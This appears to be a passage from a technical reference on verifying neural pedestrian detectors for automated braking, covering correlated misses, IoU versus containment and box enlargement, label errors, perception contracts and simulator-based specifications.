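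SMIRK's results suggest that the detector's misses are not independent. In the final test data, the detector on its own missed a pedestrian within 80 metres 210 times in 158,066 images. If these misses were independent, about three of the 152,395 five-frame sequences would contain two or more of them. Borg and colleagues counted 201, nearly 70 times as many. Pedestrians at the edge of the image seem to be part of the cause. The detector missed 165 pedestrians within 50 metres, and also 165 of the 1,031 touching the edge of the image. These are probably the same cases, and somebody who is half out of the image in one frame is likely to be half out of it in the next.

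Switching on the safety cage, SMIRK's input monitor, raised misses within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972, and the share of sequences with two or more from 0.13% to 2.3%. Over all distances, more than nine-tenths of the additional misses involved one figure, a male construction worker. No construction worker appeared in the training data, so the cage often rejected him as unfamiliar. Misses of a woman in business clothes rose only from 74 to 87. By design, once the cage rejects an object, it also rejects it in every later frame. Missing construction workers is especially concerning because road workers spend more time standing in the road than most people do.

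SMIRK's frame rule limits the share of sequences with more than one miss. The written requirement sets the limit at 1%, but the table of results uses 3%. The complete system had more than one miss in 2.3% of sequences, so it passes only under the 3% limit.

The same problem affects the Markov chains. A chain that uses only an average table draws a new detection at every step without accounting for the detector having just missed this person. Engineers could add recent misses to the chain's state, but they would then need data on how misses follow one another, which an ordinary confusion matrix doesn't contain.

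Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on a form of independence between different sensors. They want dangerous sensing errors to occur less than once in a billion hours, which is too rare to test directly, so they combine three subsystems by majority vote. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability p, and any two miss it together with probability at most c × p², the vote misses it with probability at most 3cp². A small c is plausible for a camera and a radar, which tend to fail for different reasons, but not for two successive frames from one camera.

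How the monitor counts detections affects whether the car can stop in time after a miss. A monitor that needs three detections in a row has to start again after a miss. If the miss comes in the third frame, the car travels another 4.2 metres before it brakes, but it has only 2.3 metres to spare. If the monitor accepts any three detections in four frames, the car travels only 1.4 metres further, so it can still stop in time after one miss. The box must then be more accurate, with its bottom at most one row too high instead of four. Neither monitor helps a pedestrian whom the detector misses in every frame.

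## Which measure of overlap keeps a pedestrian safe?

The word "covers" in the requirement on the detector still needs a precise definition. Whether the car stops in time depends on which part of the pedestrian the box leaves out, as well as on the IoU, so setting a minimum IoU alone is not enough.

### Two errors with the same IoU

In the running example, the true box of a pedestrian 30 metres away is 16.7 pixels wide and 56.7 tall. Suppose the detector returns a box of the same size, but slightly misplaced. If it is 3.3 pixels too far right, which is 0.1 metres on the road, the IoU is (16.7 − 3.3) / (16.7 + 3.3), or two thirds. If it is 11.3 pixels too high instead, the IoU is (56.7 − 11.3) / (56.7 + 11.3), which is also two thirds.

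The sideways error matters only for someone at the edge of the car's path, whom the monitor might place just outside it. The upward error raises the bottom of the box from 50 rows below the horizon to 38.7, so the monitor computes a range of 39 metres instead of 30. If the box stays too high by a fifth of the pedestrian's height as the car approaches, the monitor won't put her within 30 metres until she is 23 metres away. By the time the monitor has waited for three frames and the brakes have engaged, the car can no longer stop in time and hits her at about 25 km/h.

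Tanaka, Aoki and colleagues, in *Specification Based Testing of Object Detection for Automated Driving Systems via BBSL*, measured how often this kind of disagreement occurs. They used 349 images from KITTI, a set of street scenes photographed from a car, and a rule that the car must stop if a vehicle's box reaches the bottom 100 rows of the image. By the human-drawn labels, 569 of the 2,736 vehicles required a stop. For 28 of these, the detector's box had an IoU of at least 0.6 but would not have triggered the stop. For another 34, the IoU was below 0.6 but the car would still have stopped.

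The 28 failures may overstate the danger. In the one Tanaka and colleagues illustrate, the box fits well but falls just short of the line, so a small margin would have caught it. A minimum IoU doesn't provide that margin, because it allows the same amount of error in every direction.

### Containment

*Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) gives an example where the box with the lower IoU is the safe one. One box has an IoU above 0.5 with the pedestrian but leaves part of her outside. The other contains all of her but is so large that its IoU is below 0.5. A car that avoids the box but treats everything outside it as free road could hit her in the first case but not in the second.

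For example, Box A from the start of this reference had an IoU of 0.6 but missed the leftmost quarter of the pedestrian. A box centred on her and 1.5 times as wide and tall as the true box has an IoU of only 0.44, but covers all of her.

Cheng and colleagues therefore call a detection safe if the predicted box contains the whole labelled box. This condition, called containment, consists of four inequalities, one for each edge. In the running example, the inequality for the bottom edge stops the monitor from overestimating the range, and those for the sides stop it from placing a pedestrian outside the path when part of her is in it. The monitor doesn't need the inequality for the top edge, because it never uses the position of the head. Containment is stricter than necessary here, but it is easy to state and also suits monitors that treat the space outside a box as free.

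A detector trained to draw tight boxes will probably often cut off a pixel or two of the pedestrian, so its raw boxes will rarely all satisfy containment. One remedy is to enlarge every box before the monitor uses it.

### How much must the box grow?

Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, prove that if a box has an IoU of at least α with the true box, multiplying its width and height by

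*k = (2 − α) / α*

while keeping its centre fixed always makes it contain the true box. Call the detector's box D, the true box T and the rectangle they share I. The proof has four steps:

1. D and T together cover at least as much area as T alone. So if I is at least α times their combined area, it is also at least α times the area of T.
2. I lies inside T, so its width and height are each some fraction of T's. The product of the two fractions is at least α and neither exceeds 1, so each fraction is at least α.
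3. In the worst case for the width, I is only α times as wide as T and lies against one side of it. If I has width w, the far side of T is w/α − w beyond its edge. To reach that far, the half-width of I must grow from w/2 to w/2 + w/α − w, which is (2 − α)/α times as much. The same holds for the height.
4. D contains I. Since D is at least as wide and tall as I, enlarging both by the same factor moves each edge of D outwards at least as far as the matching edge of I. The enlarged D therefore contains the enlarged I, which contains T.

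No smaller factor works in every case, because a box as tall as T but only α times as wide, lying against one side of T, needs exactly this enlargement.

The second step also shows that a box that isn't enlarged can miss up to a share 1 − α of the pedestrian's height. At the common threshold of 0.5, the box could end at her waist, and she would appear to be 69 metres away instead of 30. The monitor in the running example can tolerate a bottom edge four rows too high, or about 7% of her height. Guaranteeing an error no larger than that would require an IoU threshold of about 0.93.

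Schuster and colleagues compared their formula with the enlargement that a small YOLO detector actually needed. They measured this enlargement on the widths of cars in training images from CARLA, a driving simulator.

| IoU at least | Factor that always suffices | Largest factor measured | Average factor measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.261 | 1.075 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.444 | 1.044 |
| 0.9 | 1.222 | 1.128 | 1.023 |

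Most cars needed almost no enlargement, but a few needed a lot. At a threshold of 0.5, the largest measured factor is ten standard deviations above the average. An engineer who chose the average plus six standard deviations, a factor of 1.78, would have left at least one car in the same data partly uncovered. Another image could also require a factor larger than the measured maximum. The formula avoids this problem, but it assumes that the IoU never falls below α, which the theorem doesn't help to establish.

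### What the enlargement costs

Part of the enlargement may be unnecessary if the motion planner, the component that chooses the car's path, already keeps a fixed distance from every object. Schuster and colleagues show that with a buffer of X metres on each side, the width factor can fall to k − 2X/W, though never below 1. Here W is the greatest width an object of this kind can have.

A buffer helps only a little for cars. The largest car that German law allows is 7.43 metres wide when seen along its diagonal, so a half-metre buffer reduces the widening factor from 3 to 2.87. If the IoU is at least 0.9, a buffer of 0.82 metres makes widening unnecessary. Pedestrians are much narrower. If W is half a metre, the half-metre buffer reduces the factor from 3 to 1, so the box needs no widening.

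But this deals with the sideways error, which was already minor. A missing lower half makes the pedestrian seem 39 metres farther away than she is, and no practical buffer makes up for that, so the height of the box still needs the full enlargement.

At an IoU of two thirds, the factor is 2. Doubling the upward-shifted box moves its bottom edge to 67 rows below the horizon, so a pedestrian 30 metres away appears to be 22 metres away. If the error stays proportional to distance, the monitor starts counting frames when she is 40 metres away, 10 metres earlier than necessary.

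The car can't distinguish accurate boxes from inaccurate ones, so it has to enlarge them all, which causes larger errors for the accurate ones. A perfect box, once doubled, places the pedestrian at 19 metres, and the monitor starts counting when she is 47 metres away. The car would then stop about 20 metres short of her. This is safe, but many pedestrians would have left the road by themselves while the car covered those extra metres.

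### Measures that count only the dangerous errors

IoU falls when a box is too large as well as when it is too small. *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) instead uses intersection over ground truth, the shared area divided by the area of the true box alone. It equals 1 exactly when the predicted box contains the whole true box, however large the predicted box is. Box A scores 0.75, and the oversized box scores 1.

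This removes the penalty for large boxes but doesn't account for direction. In the running example, the sideways and upward shifts both score 0.8.

Liao and colleagues therefore also require that the detector not place an object farther away than it is. They study detectors that return three-dimensional boxes, and a box that is too far away can still contain the object in the image if it is large enough. In the running example, the monitor computes the range from the bottom edge of the box, so containment already rules out an overestimate on a flat road. If a separate network estimated the range, that network would need its own guarantee.

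One of their scores multiplies the measures of overlap by the ratio of true to predicted distance, capped at 1. Applying this ratio to the running example leaves the sideways shift at 0.8 but reduces the upward shift to 0.62, which ranks the two errors correctly. *EC-IoU* (2024) has a similar aim and gives more weight to the parts of an object nearest to the car.

Some evidence suggests that these measures track safety better than ordinary ones. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how strongly several scores correlate with collision rates in simulated driving. The correlation was 0.699 for the usual accuracy score, mean average precision, and 0.806 for a broader accuracy score. A score based only on coverage and distance reached 0.814, barely above the broader accuracy score, but the average of those two scores reached 0.925. So coverage seems to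 add information to accuracy rather than replace it.

In the same paper, the choice of measure changes how useful roadside laser sensors appear to be. Adding them to a car's own sensors raised its detection score from 57 to 67.5. When the researchers matched boxes by EC-IoU instead, the score rose only from 55.1 to 55.8, because the combined system tended to place objects slightly too far from the car. They also added EC-IoU to the training of a complete driving model, and its collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, although its ordinary detection scores became slightly worse.

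A useless detector that always made the car brake could satisfy a one-sided measure, just as it could satisfy assumption A. Liao and colleagues (2022) therefore kept an ordinary accuracy term in training. A provable requirement can avoid the problem by limiting each edge separately. In the running example, "covers" could mean that the sides of the box enclose the pedestrian and its bottom edge is at most four rows too high or ten rows too low. A pedestrian at 30 metres would then appear no closer than 25 metres. This requirement is weaker than containment where the monitor has some slack, and stricter where a large box would cause needless braking.

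### Overlap falls with distance

A fixed IoU threshold also becomes harder to meet as a pedestrian gets farther away. If the box is one pixel too far to the side, the IoU is 0.96 at 10 metres, 0.89 at 30 and 0.79 at 60, because the pedestrian looks smaller in the image and one pixel is a larger share of their width.

Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues observed this decline in CARLA in *From Evaluation to Verification*. They tested a network on 486 simulated images containing 1,196 pedestrians at distances of up to 120 metres, and average IoU fell roughly linearly with distance. IoU stayed at or above 0.5 for every pedestrian in the test set up to a distance of 33 metres, and at or above 0.15 up to 54 metres.

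The first figure, 33 metres, is slightly more than the 30 metres that the running example needs, but an IoU of 0.5 requires an enlargement factor of 3. With that factor, even a perfectly placed box would make a pedestrian at 30 metres appear to be at 14, and the monitor would start counting frames when she was 64 metres away. In town, the car would brake for many people who were never in danger.

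The results also don't transfer directly to a detector. The network labelled individual pixels instead of drawing boxes, so its IoU compares irregular shapes, but the enlargement theorem applies only to upright rectangles. All the images came from one simulated town in unchanging daytime weather.

One of the worst results in the test came from an error in the reference boxes. The software that generated them had put two pedestrians at very different distances into the same box, and the network had detected the pedestrian it seemed to have missed.

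### Does the label enclose the pedestrian?

Every measure of overlap needs a true box to compare with, and on real photographs engineers have only the label that somebody drew. Cheng and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to turn a safety argument into a formal proof. Their detector had a post-processing step that enlarged every box by the largest factors needed on the training images, which in their example were 1.9 for the width and 1.2 for the height. They wanted to prove that in the operating domain, the roads and conditions the car is meant for, the enlarged box always covers the real pedestrian. They started with two premises:

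- On every training image, the enlarged box covers the label.
- The training images represent the operating domain so faithfully that whatever is true of the detector on all of them is also true in the operating domain.

When they translated this argument into logic for PVS, a program that checks proofs, the conclusion didn't follow. They had to add the assumptions that the label covers the real pedestrian, and that if box A covers box B and B covers C, then A covers C. With these additions, PVS accepted the proof.

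The rule about three boxes is a mathematical fact that any reader would supply without noticing, but the claim about labels could be false, so somebody has to check it. Cheng and colleagues point out that some established methods for combining evidence would have assigned the conclusion 100% confidence if both original premises had 100% confidence, even though the conclusion didn't follow from them.

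The premise about training images is much too strong. Cheng and colleagues themselves call it extremely strong and say they chose it to keep the example simple. Taken literally, it covers every property an image can have, including being in the training set, so it holds only if every image the car encounters is already in the training set.

The claim about labels can at least be measured, and the results so far are poor. A human recheck of KITTI's pedestrian labels in *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) found that at least 18% were missing or inaccurate. A larger recheck in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) increased the number of labelled pedestrians from 4,487 to 7,381, partly because the original annotators had deliberately left some regions unlabelled. Across all object types, the 2026 paper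 judged 18.1% of the original KITTI labels to be misaligned, or 5.5% when counting only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class the annotators largely agreed on. The 57-pixel pedestrian in the running example is tall enough for this stricter count.

Even these figures probably miss many errors that matter for braking. The 2025 recheck called a label misaligned only if its IoU with the corrected box was below 0.5. A label that cuts four rows off the pedestrian's feet uses up the monitor's entire tolerance, but its IoU is 0.93, so the recheck would count it as correct. Smaller errors seem to be common. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) reports that researchers correcting 97 KITTI images by hand adjusted 494 of the 566 original boxes, including 42 around pedestrians, to fit the visible object better. Some of the original boxes may have been too large, which would be harmless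 here because they would still cover the pedestrian.

Engineers could assume a limit on how wrong the labels are, instead of assuming that they are perfect. If they know that a label's bottom edge is never more than four rows too high, they can extend every label down by four rows and prove that the detector's box reaches the extended edge. A pedestrian at 30 metres would then appear no farther away than that. If her label was accurate, a box that only just reached the extended edge would place her at 28 metres. This distorts distances far less than doubling every box, but it doesn't protect pedestrians whom nobody labelled.

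## How is the weakest sufficient requirement found for a whole control loop?

So far, the requirement on the detector has come from hand calculation: a distance of 30 metres, three frames in a row and a bottom edge at most four rows too high. These limits are enough for the car to stop, but they are partly stricter than necessary, which makes the proof about the network harder. Engineers can instead calculate the requirement from the whole loop of detector, monitor, brakes and road by using a perception contract, which lists the allowed outputs for every true state.

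### The two conditions

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines a contract by two conditions. Let x be the true state, such as the distance to a pedestrian, and let e be the environment, which is everything else that affects the image, such as the light. The perception system returns the output o(x, e). For each state x, the contract C gives a set of allowed outputs, C(x).

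- Conformance: for every state x and environment e in the range considered, o(x, e) is in C(x).
- Correctness: the system stays safe if a substitute takes the place of the perception system and returns an arbitrary output from C(x) at each step.

Together, these conditions imply that the real system is safe, provided that the range considered includes every state it can reach. The proof is by induction on time steps. Both versions of the system start in the same state. If the real system is in a state that is also reachable with the substitute, then by conformance the real output is one that the substitute could have returned, so the next real state is also reachable with the substitute. The real system therefore visits only states that are reachable with the substitute, and by correctness those are all safe.

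This is the assume-guarantee rule with C as the assumption A. Conformance is the statement about the network, and correctness is the statement about the rest of the car.

Li and colleagues say a very crude overestimate of the reachable states is enough to apply the proviso. The exact set depends on how well the car's detector works, which is part of what the proof is supposed to establish, so relying on it could make the proof circular. A car that starts 100 metres from a pedestrian and can't reverse, for example, is never more than 100 metres from her, whatever the detector reports. Engineers can check conformance over that whole range and then use the contract to prove a much stronger result.

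In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) use a version of the definition that avoids the problem. They choose a set of safe states and require that, from any state in the set, every allowed output keeps the system in the set. Conformance then has to hold only inside the set.

### A braking car in one dimension

Take the car from the running example, driving at 13.9 metres per second towards a pedestrian who stands in its path. To begin with, let the monitor brake after a single frame with an estimated range of 30 metres or less. Reaction, braking and the safety margin take 23.5 metres, and the car moves 1.4 metres between frames. The state is the true distance, and the weakest contract that keeps the pedestrian safe is:

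| True distance, car not yet braking | Allowed outputs |
|---|---|
| 24.9 metres or more | Anything, including no detection |
| 23.5 to 24.9 metres | A pedestrian at an estimated 30 metres or less |
| Under 23.5 metres | Anything, because the car can't get here without braking |

Exactly one frame falls in the 1.4 metres covered by the middle row. If the detector reports the pedestrian in that frame, the car stops in time. A weaker contract would have to allow some other output for that frame, and the car could then drive past the last point where it can stop in time.

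The monitor in the running example brakes after three detections in a row, so its state must also include the number of consecutive detections so far. The same reasoning gives a contract that allows any network output when the true distance is more than 27.7 metres, the total stopping distance calculated earlier. Closer than that, the contract requires a detection at an estimated 30 metres or less in every frame until the monitor brakes. The true distance shrinks while the 30-metre limit stays fixed, so the tolerance grows. The bottom edge of the box may be four rows too high in the first of the three frames, seven in the second and ten in the third, whereas the hand-derived requirement allowed only four rows in every frame.

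Like assumption A, this contract needs a second requirement that limits false alarms. Engineers could add the empty road as a state and forbid detections within 30 metres in that state.

Conformance is much harder to prove than correctness, which took a few lines of arithmetic. Although the contract covers a narrower range of distances and requires less accuracy than assumption A, a proof of conformance must still cover every kind of pedestrian.

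### Lane keeping

In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues built a contract for a small electric car that follows a lane in a simulator. A neural network called LaneNet finds the lane markings, and other code computes the car's distance from the centre of the lane and the angle between the car and the lane. A standard steering controller uses these two numbers.

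The researchers considered positions within 1.2 metres of the centre and angles up to 15 degrees, and divided these states into as many as 160 cells. In each cell they worked in two steps:

1. They fitted a linear formula that predicts LaneNet's output from the true values. This captures the network's systematic errors, and the prediction becomes the centre of the allowed set.
2. They computed how far the output could stray from that centre before the controller might steer the car further off course. The allowed set is a disc that stops just short of this distance.

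The data determine where each allowed set lies, and the safety requirement determines its size. The researchers then replaced LaneNet with the contract and used CBMC, a tool that checks C programs, to confirm that the controller's code never lets the car's tracking error grow. This proved correctness, at least for their equations of how the car moves.

They only estimated conformance. For each cell, they collected at least 300 simulated images of roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn, and counted how many of LaneNet's outputs fell inside the disc. With the finest division into cells, the share inside the disc exceeded 90% in several cells but was close to zero around the centre of the lane.

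The method did worst where the car is safest because it required that the tracking error never grow. If a car is already perfectly centred, almost any perception error takes it further off course, so this requirement allows almost no outputs. When Hsieh and colleagues required only that the tracking error stay below a fixed limit, the problem at the centre disappeared, and only cells with unsafe states still scored low. A contract is therefore the weakest only relative to the safety property its designers chose to maintain.

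The researchers' conclusion that the whole system is safe in the cells that scored above 90% is too strong. The model of the car advances in steps of a tenth of a second, so a share of 90% means that roughly one output per second falls outside the contract, and the proof doesn't cover what happens next. Many of these outputs may be harmless, since a disc rarely includes every safe output, but showing this would need a separate argument. In an earlier version of the work, *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues say they will not attempt to prove that the network matches the contract, and offer statistical evidence instead.

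### Landing an aircraft

In the landing study, Li and colleagues also use data to set the size of the allowed sets. Their algorithm fits a contract that contains a chosen share of the perception system's outputs, then computes every position the aircraft could then reach. If some of these positions are unsafe, the algorithm discards lighting conditions in which perception performs badly, divides the starting positions into smaller groups and repeats the process. It returns either a contract and a set of acceptable conditions or a case in which the aircraft fails.

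The simulated aircraft starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point and 120 metres up. A neural network finds key points on the runway, and geometric code computes the aircraft's position and orientation from them. To be safe, the aircraft must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes that lead to the runway. The environment has two parameters, the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

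After 12 rounds, the algorithm found a contract that provably keeps the aircraft inside the boxes and that contained 92.4% of about 40,000 sampled outputs. The conditions it discarded included some with nearly normal light, in which glare from the sun hid the key points. The aircraft left the boxes in 8 of 10 simulated landings under discarded conditions. Operators can use the discarded conditions to decide when not to rely on the system. The method would be harder to apply to a pedestrian detector, because two numbers can't describe everything that affects a person's appearance.

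The researchers again only estimated conformance, this time by simulating 30 landings in the acceptable conditions. All 30 stayed inside the boxes, but only about 98.6% of the roughly 30,000 outputs satisfied the contract, an average of around 14 violations per landing. The conformance condition was therefore false, so the evidence that these landings are safe comes from the simulations. Thirty successes in 30 landings imply, with 95% confidence, that at most 9.5% of such landings would fail.

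The same paper applies the algorithm to a racing drone whose position estimates were much less reliable. The researchers aimed for a conformance of only 70% and measured 72.4%. All 20 simulated flights in the accepted conditions succeeded, and 19 of 20 in other conditions failed. In the landing, racing and lane-keeping studies, "verified" means that the researchers proved the loop safe assuming the perception system satisfies the contract, but did not prove that it does.

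### Calculating the requirement without the network

Li and colleagues describe another method, by Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues, that computes the weakest assumption about a perception component before considering the network itself. It uses only the safety requirement and the other components. Păsăreanu's group used it to analyse a system that steers with TaxiNet, a network for guiding aircraft along taxiways. They modelled the system as a finite set of states with probabilities of moving between them.

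If we leave out the probabilities, a computer can find a weakest assumption by working backwards from failure. In the braking example, it first marks every state in which the car is less than 23.5 metres away and not yet braking. It then marks every state from which all possible outputs lead to a marked state, and repeats this until nothing is left to mark. The weakest assumption forbids exactly the outputs that lead from an unmarked state to a marked one. This procedure gives the 27.7-metre contract for the three-frame monitor.

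An assumption computed this way remains valid when engineers retrain or replace the network, but it may be stricter than any network can satisfy. A contract fitted to data, by contrast, describes what the network usually does but may not be safe.

*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) derives a weakest requirement by algebra. Suppose the whole system must ensure g whenever the assumption a holds, and the existing components together ensure g′ whenever a′ holds. The requirement on the missing component, called the quotient, is that it must ensure both g and a′ whenever a and g′ hold. Every other requirement that would make the system safe is at least as strict.

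The term a′ is easy to forget. In the paper's main study, a simulated warehouse robot must reach a dock without coming within 0.40 metres of a worker who crosses its path. The missing component is the controller. The robot's perception is accurate only if the robot turns slowly while a person is in view, so the controller has to respect that limit as well as avoid the worker. Of 384 possible designs, a requirement derived from the quotient accepted 12, all of which were safe even when the other components performed as badly as their contracts allow. A requirement that covered only the robot's mission accepted 112 designs, of which 88 were unsafe under the same conditions.

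The researchers also treated perception as the missing component. The quotient then required observations to be at most 0.40 seconds old and the error in a person's position to be within 0.30 metres. The contract they wrote for perception applies the 0.30-metre limit only to overestimates of the gap between robot and person, much as the braking monitor needs protection only from overestimates of range.

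The age limit matters because a worker's nearest limb may approach at up to 1.5 metres per second while the robot also moves. Once the controller allows for this movement and all the errors, a robot at its full speed of 0.5 metres per second needs a reported gap of about 1.6 metres to guarantee a true gap of 0.40 metres. The braking example needs a similar condition, which is missing from the hand-derived requirement. The half second set aside for reaction has to include the time the detector takes to process an image, because a car at 50 km/h travels 5.6 metres in 0.40 seconds.

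The quotient's figures of 0.40 seconds and 0.30 metres are the ones the researchers had already declared for the robot's original perception system, and the fixed controller relies on them. They weren't derived from first principles as the accuracy that perception must have. A slower or more cautious robot could presumably tolerate larger errors. The algebra also doesn't account for what a component can observe, so a quotient may be impossible to satisfy.

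The evidence that perception met these obligations comes from tests. A language model wrote code that combines camera detections with laser data, and with that code the robot met its safety requirement in all 30 simulated runs. An earlier run had exposed a problem with a missing laser scan, and the researchers added that case to their tests. As with the 30 landings, this result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5%.

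### Checking the contract somewhere new

If conformance is only an estimate, it may not hold in a different town or season. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, address this with a method in three steps:

1. They divide the states into cells and record how often each size of perception error occurs in each cell. From these counts they compute ranges that, with a chosen confidence, contain the true probabilities.
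2. A program called a model checker computes the lowest probability of success that is consistent with all these ranges.
3. They collect new data where the system will operate and compute how likely it is that the error probabilities there still fall within the original ranges.

The result guarantees, with a certain confidence, that the system will succeed with at least a certain probability. If the new place differs too much from the old one, the confidence falls, so engineers can see that the original proof no longer supports the system.

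In one experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a waypoint using noisy estimates of its position. The model guaranteed success with a probability of at least 0.58. Under familiar conditions, the agent succeeded in every run, and the confidence that the ranges still applied was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten altered environments, where the agent succeeded between 2.5% and 50.5% of the time, the confidence was zero. The method therefore detects large changes. Peper and colleagues left out smaller changes because they couldn't establish whether those environments still matched the model.

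Their other experiment used a real vision network, which estimates the position of a toy car on a hill from noisy images. The guaranteed probability of reaching the top was 99.9% from two starting states, but in both the car was already close to the top and moving at or near its maximum speed.

The method has two problems for a braking car. The reported confidence is the median over all cells, so almost half of the cells could have much lower confidence. The braking car depends on the few cells between 23.5 and 27.7 metres, and the median could hide a failure there. The model also draws a new error at every step, like the Markov chains that Badithela and colleagues used, so it would underestimate the chance of three misses in a row.

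### Running a contract backwards

A moving car can't look up C(x) because the true state x is unknown. Miao and colleagues therefore invert the contract. Given an output, they find all the states in which the contract allows that output, choose the most dangerous one, and give the controller the output that a perfect perception system would return in that state.

For example, suppose a contract guarantees that the estimated range is within 20% of the true range. If the detector reports a pedestrian at 33 metres, she could be anywhere from 27.5 to 41 metres away. The monitor would normally ignore this frame because 33 metres is more than 30, but after the correction it uses the lower bound of 27.5 metres and counts the frame.

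Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected system stays safe under two main conditions. The perception system must conform to the contract, and any action that is safe in a more dangerous state must also be safe in a less dangerous one. Braking meets the second condition if nobody is driving close behind.

The method was tested on simulated cruise control, with one network that detects the vehicle ahead and another that detects the lane. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers were combined into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54. With the real networks, it crashed or left its lane in all 45 scenarios without clear weather. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and the car took on average only 2.8% longer to finish than with perfect perception.

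In the other 12 scenarios, the true state was sometimes missing from the set that the inverted contract produced. A neural network trained on 5,000 examples generated these sets, and on test data they contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The theorem is sound, but its conformance condition did not always hold in practice.

An earlier experiment on a physical drone came much closer to meeting it. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, trained a similar network whose sets missed the true position of a landing pad in fewer than 0.2% of test cases. The drone landed safely only with the correction. But the pad carried a printed marker designed for cameras to recognise, a far easier target than a pedestrian or a car in fog.

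Missed detections are a harder problem for this approach. If a detector can miss a pedestrian at any distance, an accurate contract has to allow "no detection" at every distance. Whenever the detector reports nobody, the inverted contract then allows for either an empty road or a pedestrian directly in front of the car. The pedestrian is always the most dangerous possibility, so the car would brake on every empty street. To avoid this, engineers would first have to show that the detector doesn't miss people at close range.

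## Which images show a pedestrian at 30 metres?

To prove conformance, engineers have to state which arrays of pixels a camera could produce when a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead, including pedestrians nobody has photographed. According to AI4EU's *A Simple Guide to Verifiable AI*, a definition in pixels would have to include a wheelchair user, a running child, an electric unicyclist and a skater in a low squat.

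Let s be the state of the scene, including the pedestrian's position and height, let e be the environment as before, and let g(s, e) be the image that the camera takes. The requirement on the detector N is then:

*For every state s with a pedestrian in the critical zone, and for every e, N(g(s, e)) includes a box that covers the true box.*

Geometry gives the true box fairly easily once we know s, but g is the difficult part. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls the distance between meaningful quantities and a network's input numbers the "embedding gap". *Vehicle* (2024) bridges it by splitting the proof into lemmas. One lemma shows that the network has some property on its input numbers, and another shows that the property people care about then follows, given the function that turns real quantities into those numbers. If the input is a speed, this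 function may only rescale it. For a camera, the function is g, which includes the street, the weather and the lens.

The function g draws things, which is much easier than recognising them, as any video game shows. Most attempts to bridge the gap therefore replace g with something that draws. *Generate and Verify* (Serrano, Sylla and Warren, 2020) considers it impossible to specify formally that a network classifies pedestrians correctly, and *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) raises the familiar objection that such a formula would make the network unnecessary. This argument does not apply to g, because it is about a formula that recognises things.

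### Too few images or too many

Any substitute for g may produce a set of images that omits images of real pedestrians, in which case the proof is valid but doesn't apply to them. The set may also include images that no camera would take, and the verifier then finds failures that don't matter.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, ran into the second problem when they let every pixel take any value from 0 to 1. Verification always produced counterexamples that experts rejected as unrealistic, such as images without any texture. If a set is wide enough, no network can pass. For example, if the same blurred grey image counts both as a pedestrian at 30 metres and as an empty road, a network has to draw a box to meet the requirement but can't draw one without breaking the limit on false alarms.

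Engineers are much more likely to notice that a set is too wide than that it is too narrow, because the verifier returns a strange image when the set is too wide but a successful proof when it is too narrow. Leaving out the people who are hardest to detect even makes the proof easier.

### A road drawn by formula

Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, avoided both errors by inventing a world simple enough to describe completely. It contains a straight road with a centreline and two side lines under a uniform sky. Only the camera moves. At the scale they suggest, it can be up to 2 metres to either side of the centreline, and it can turn up to 60 degrees either way. A network estimates this offset and angle from a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels. The proof has four steps:

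1. Divide the possible offsets and angles into 960,000 small tiles.
2. For each tile, trace the line of sight of every pixel to the road, and compute the range of brightness the pixel can have while the camera stays within the tile.
3. Use a solver to find the lowest and highest values the network can return for any image within those ranges.
4. Compare these values with the true offsets and angles in the tile to get the largest possible error.

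The solver took about 15 hours on 40 processors and proved that the offset is never wrong by more than 63 cm, or the angle by more than 7.13 degrees. Across 99% of the state space, the limit on the offset error is 13 cm. When Yang and Rinard sampled images, they found errors of up to 46 cm and 4.08 degrees, so the proven limits are reasonably tight.

This result is the cleanest of its kind because the set contains every image that the described world can produce, and the proof accounts for the small excess that the pixel ranges allow. The result applies to a real road only if the road looks like the described one. Yang and Rinard expect the method to work for other problems that have few variables and a camera process that can be modelled precisely.

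Describing a pedestrian takes more variables. Her position, height, direction and stride, the colours of her clothes and the angle of the sun already make about ten. With only ten values for each, there would be 10 billion tiles, which would take about 18 years at the same speed. Someone would also have to write formulas for hair and cloth.

Yang and Rinard know of no practical way to tell whether their world could have produced a given image. But checking whether the image lies within the pixel ranges of some tile is easy, and a car could use this check as an input monitor. A photograph of a real road would almost certainly fail it.

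### Putting the simulator in the formula

Carmakers already have software that draws far richer worlds. Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues (2020), in *CAMUS*, propose to make the simulator part of the property. If p is the perception network and g is now the simulator's code, the verifier has to prove

*for every s, Φ(s, p(g(s)))*

where Φ states what the output should be in state s. "Pedestrian" now has an exact definition, namely whatever the simulator draws when s contains a pedestrian. Because s also records where the pedestrian is, nobody has to draw labels by hand, and the errors in human labels disappear.

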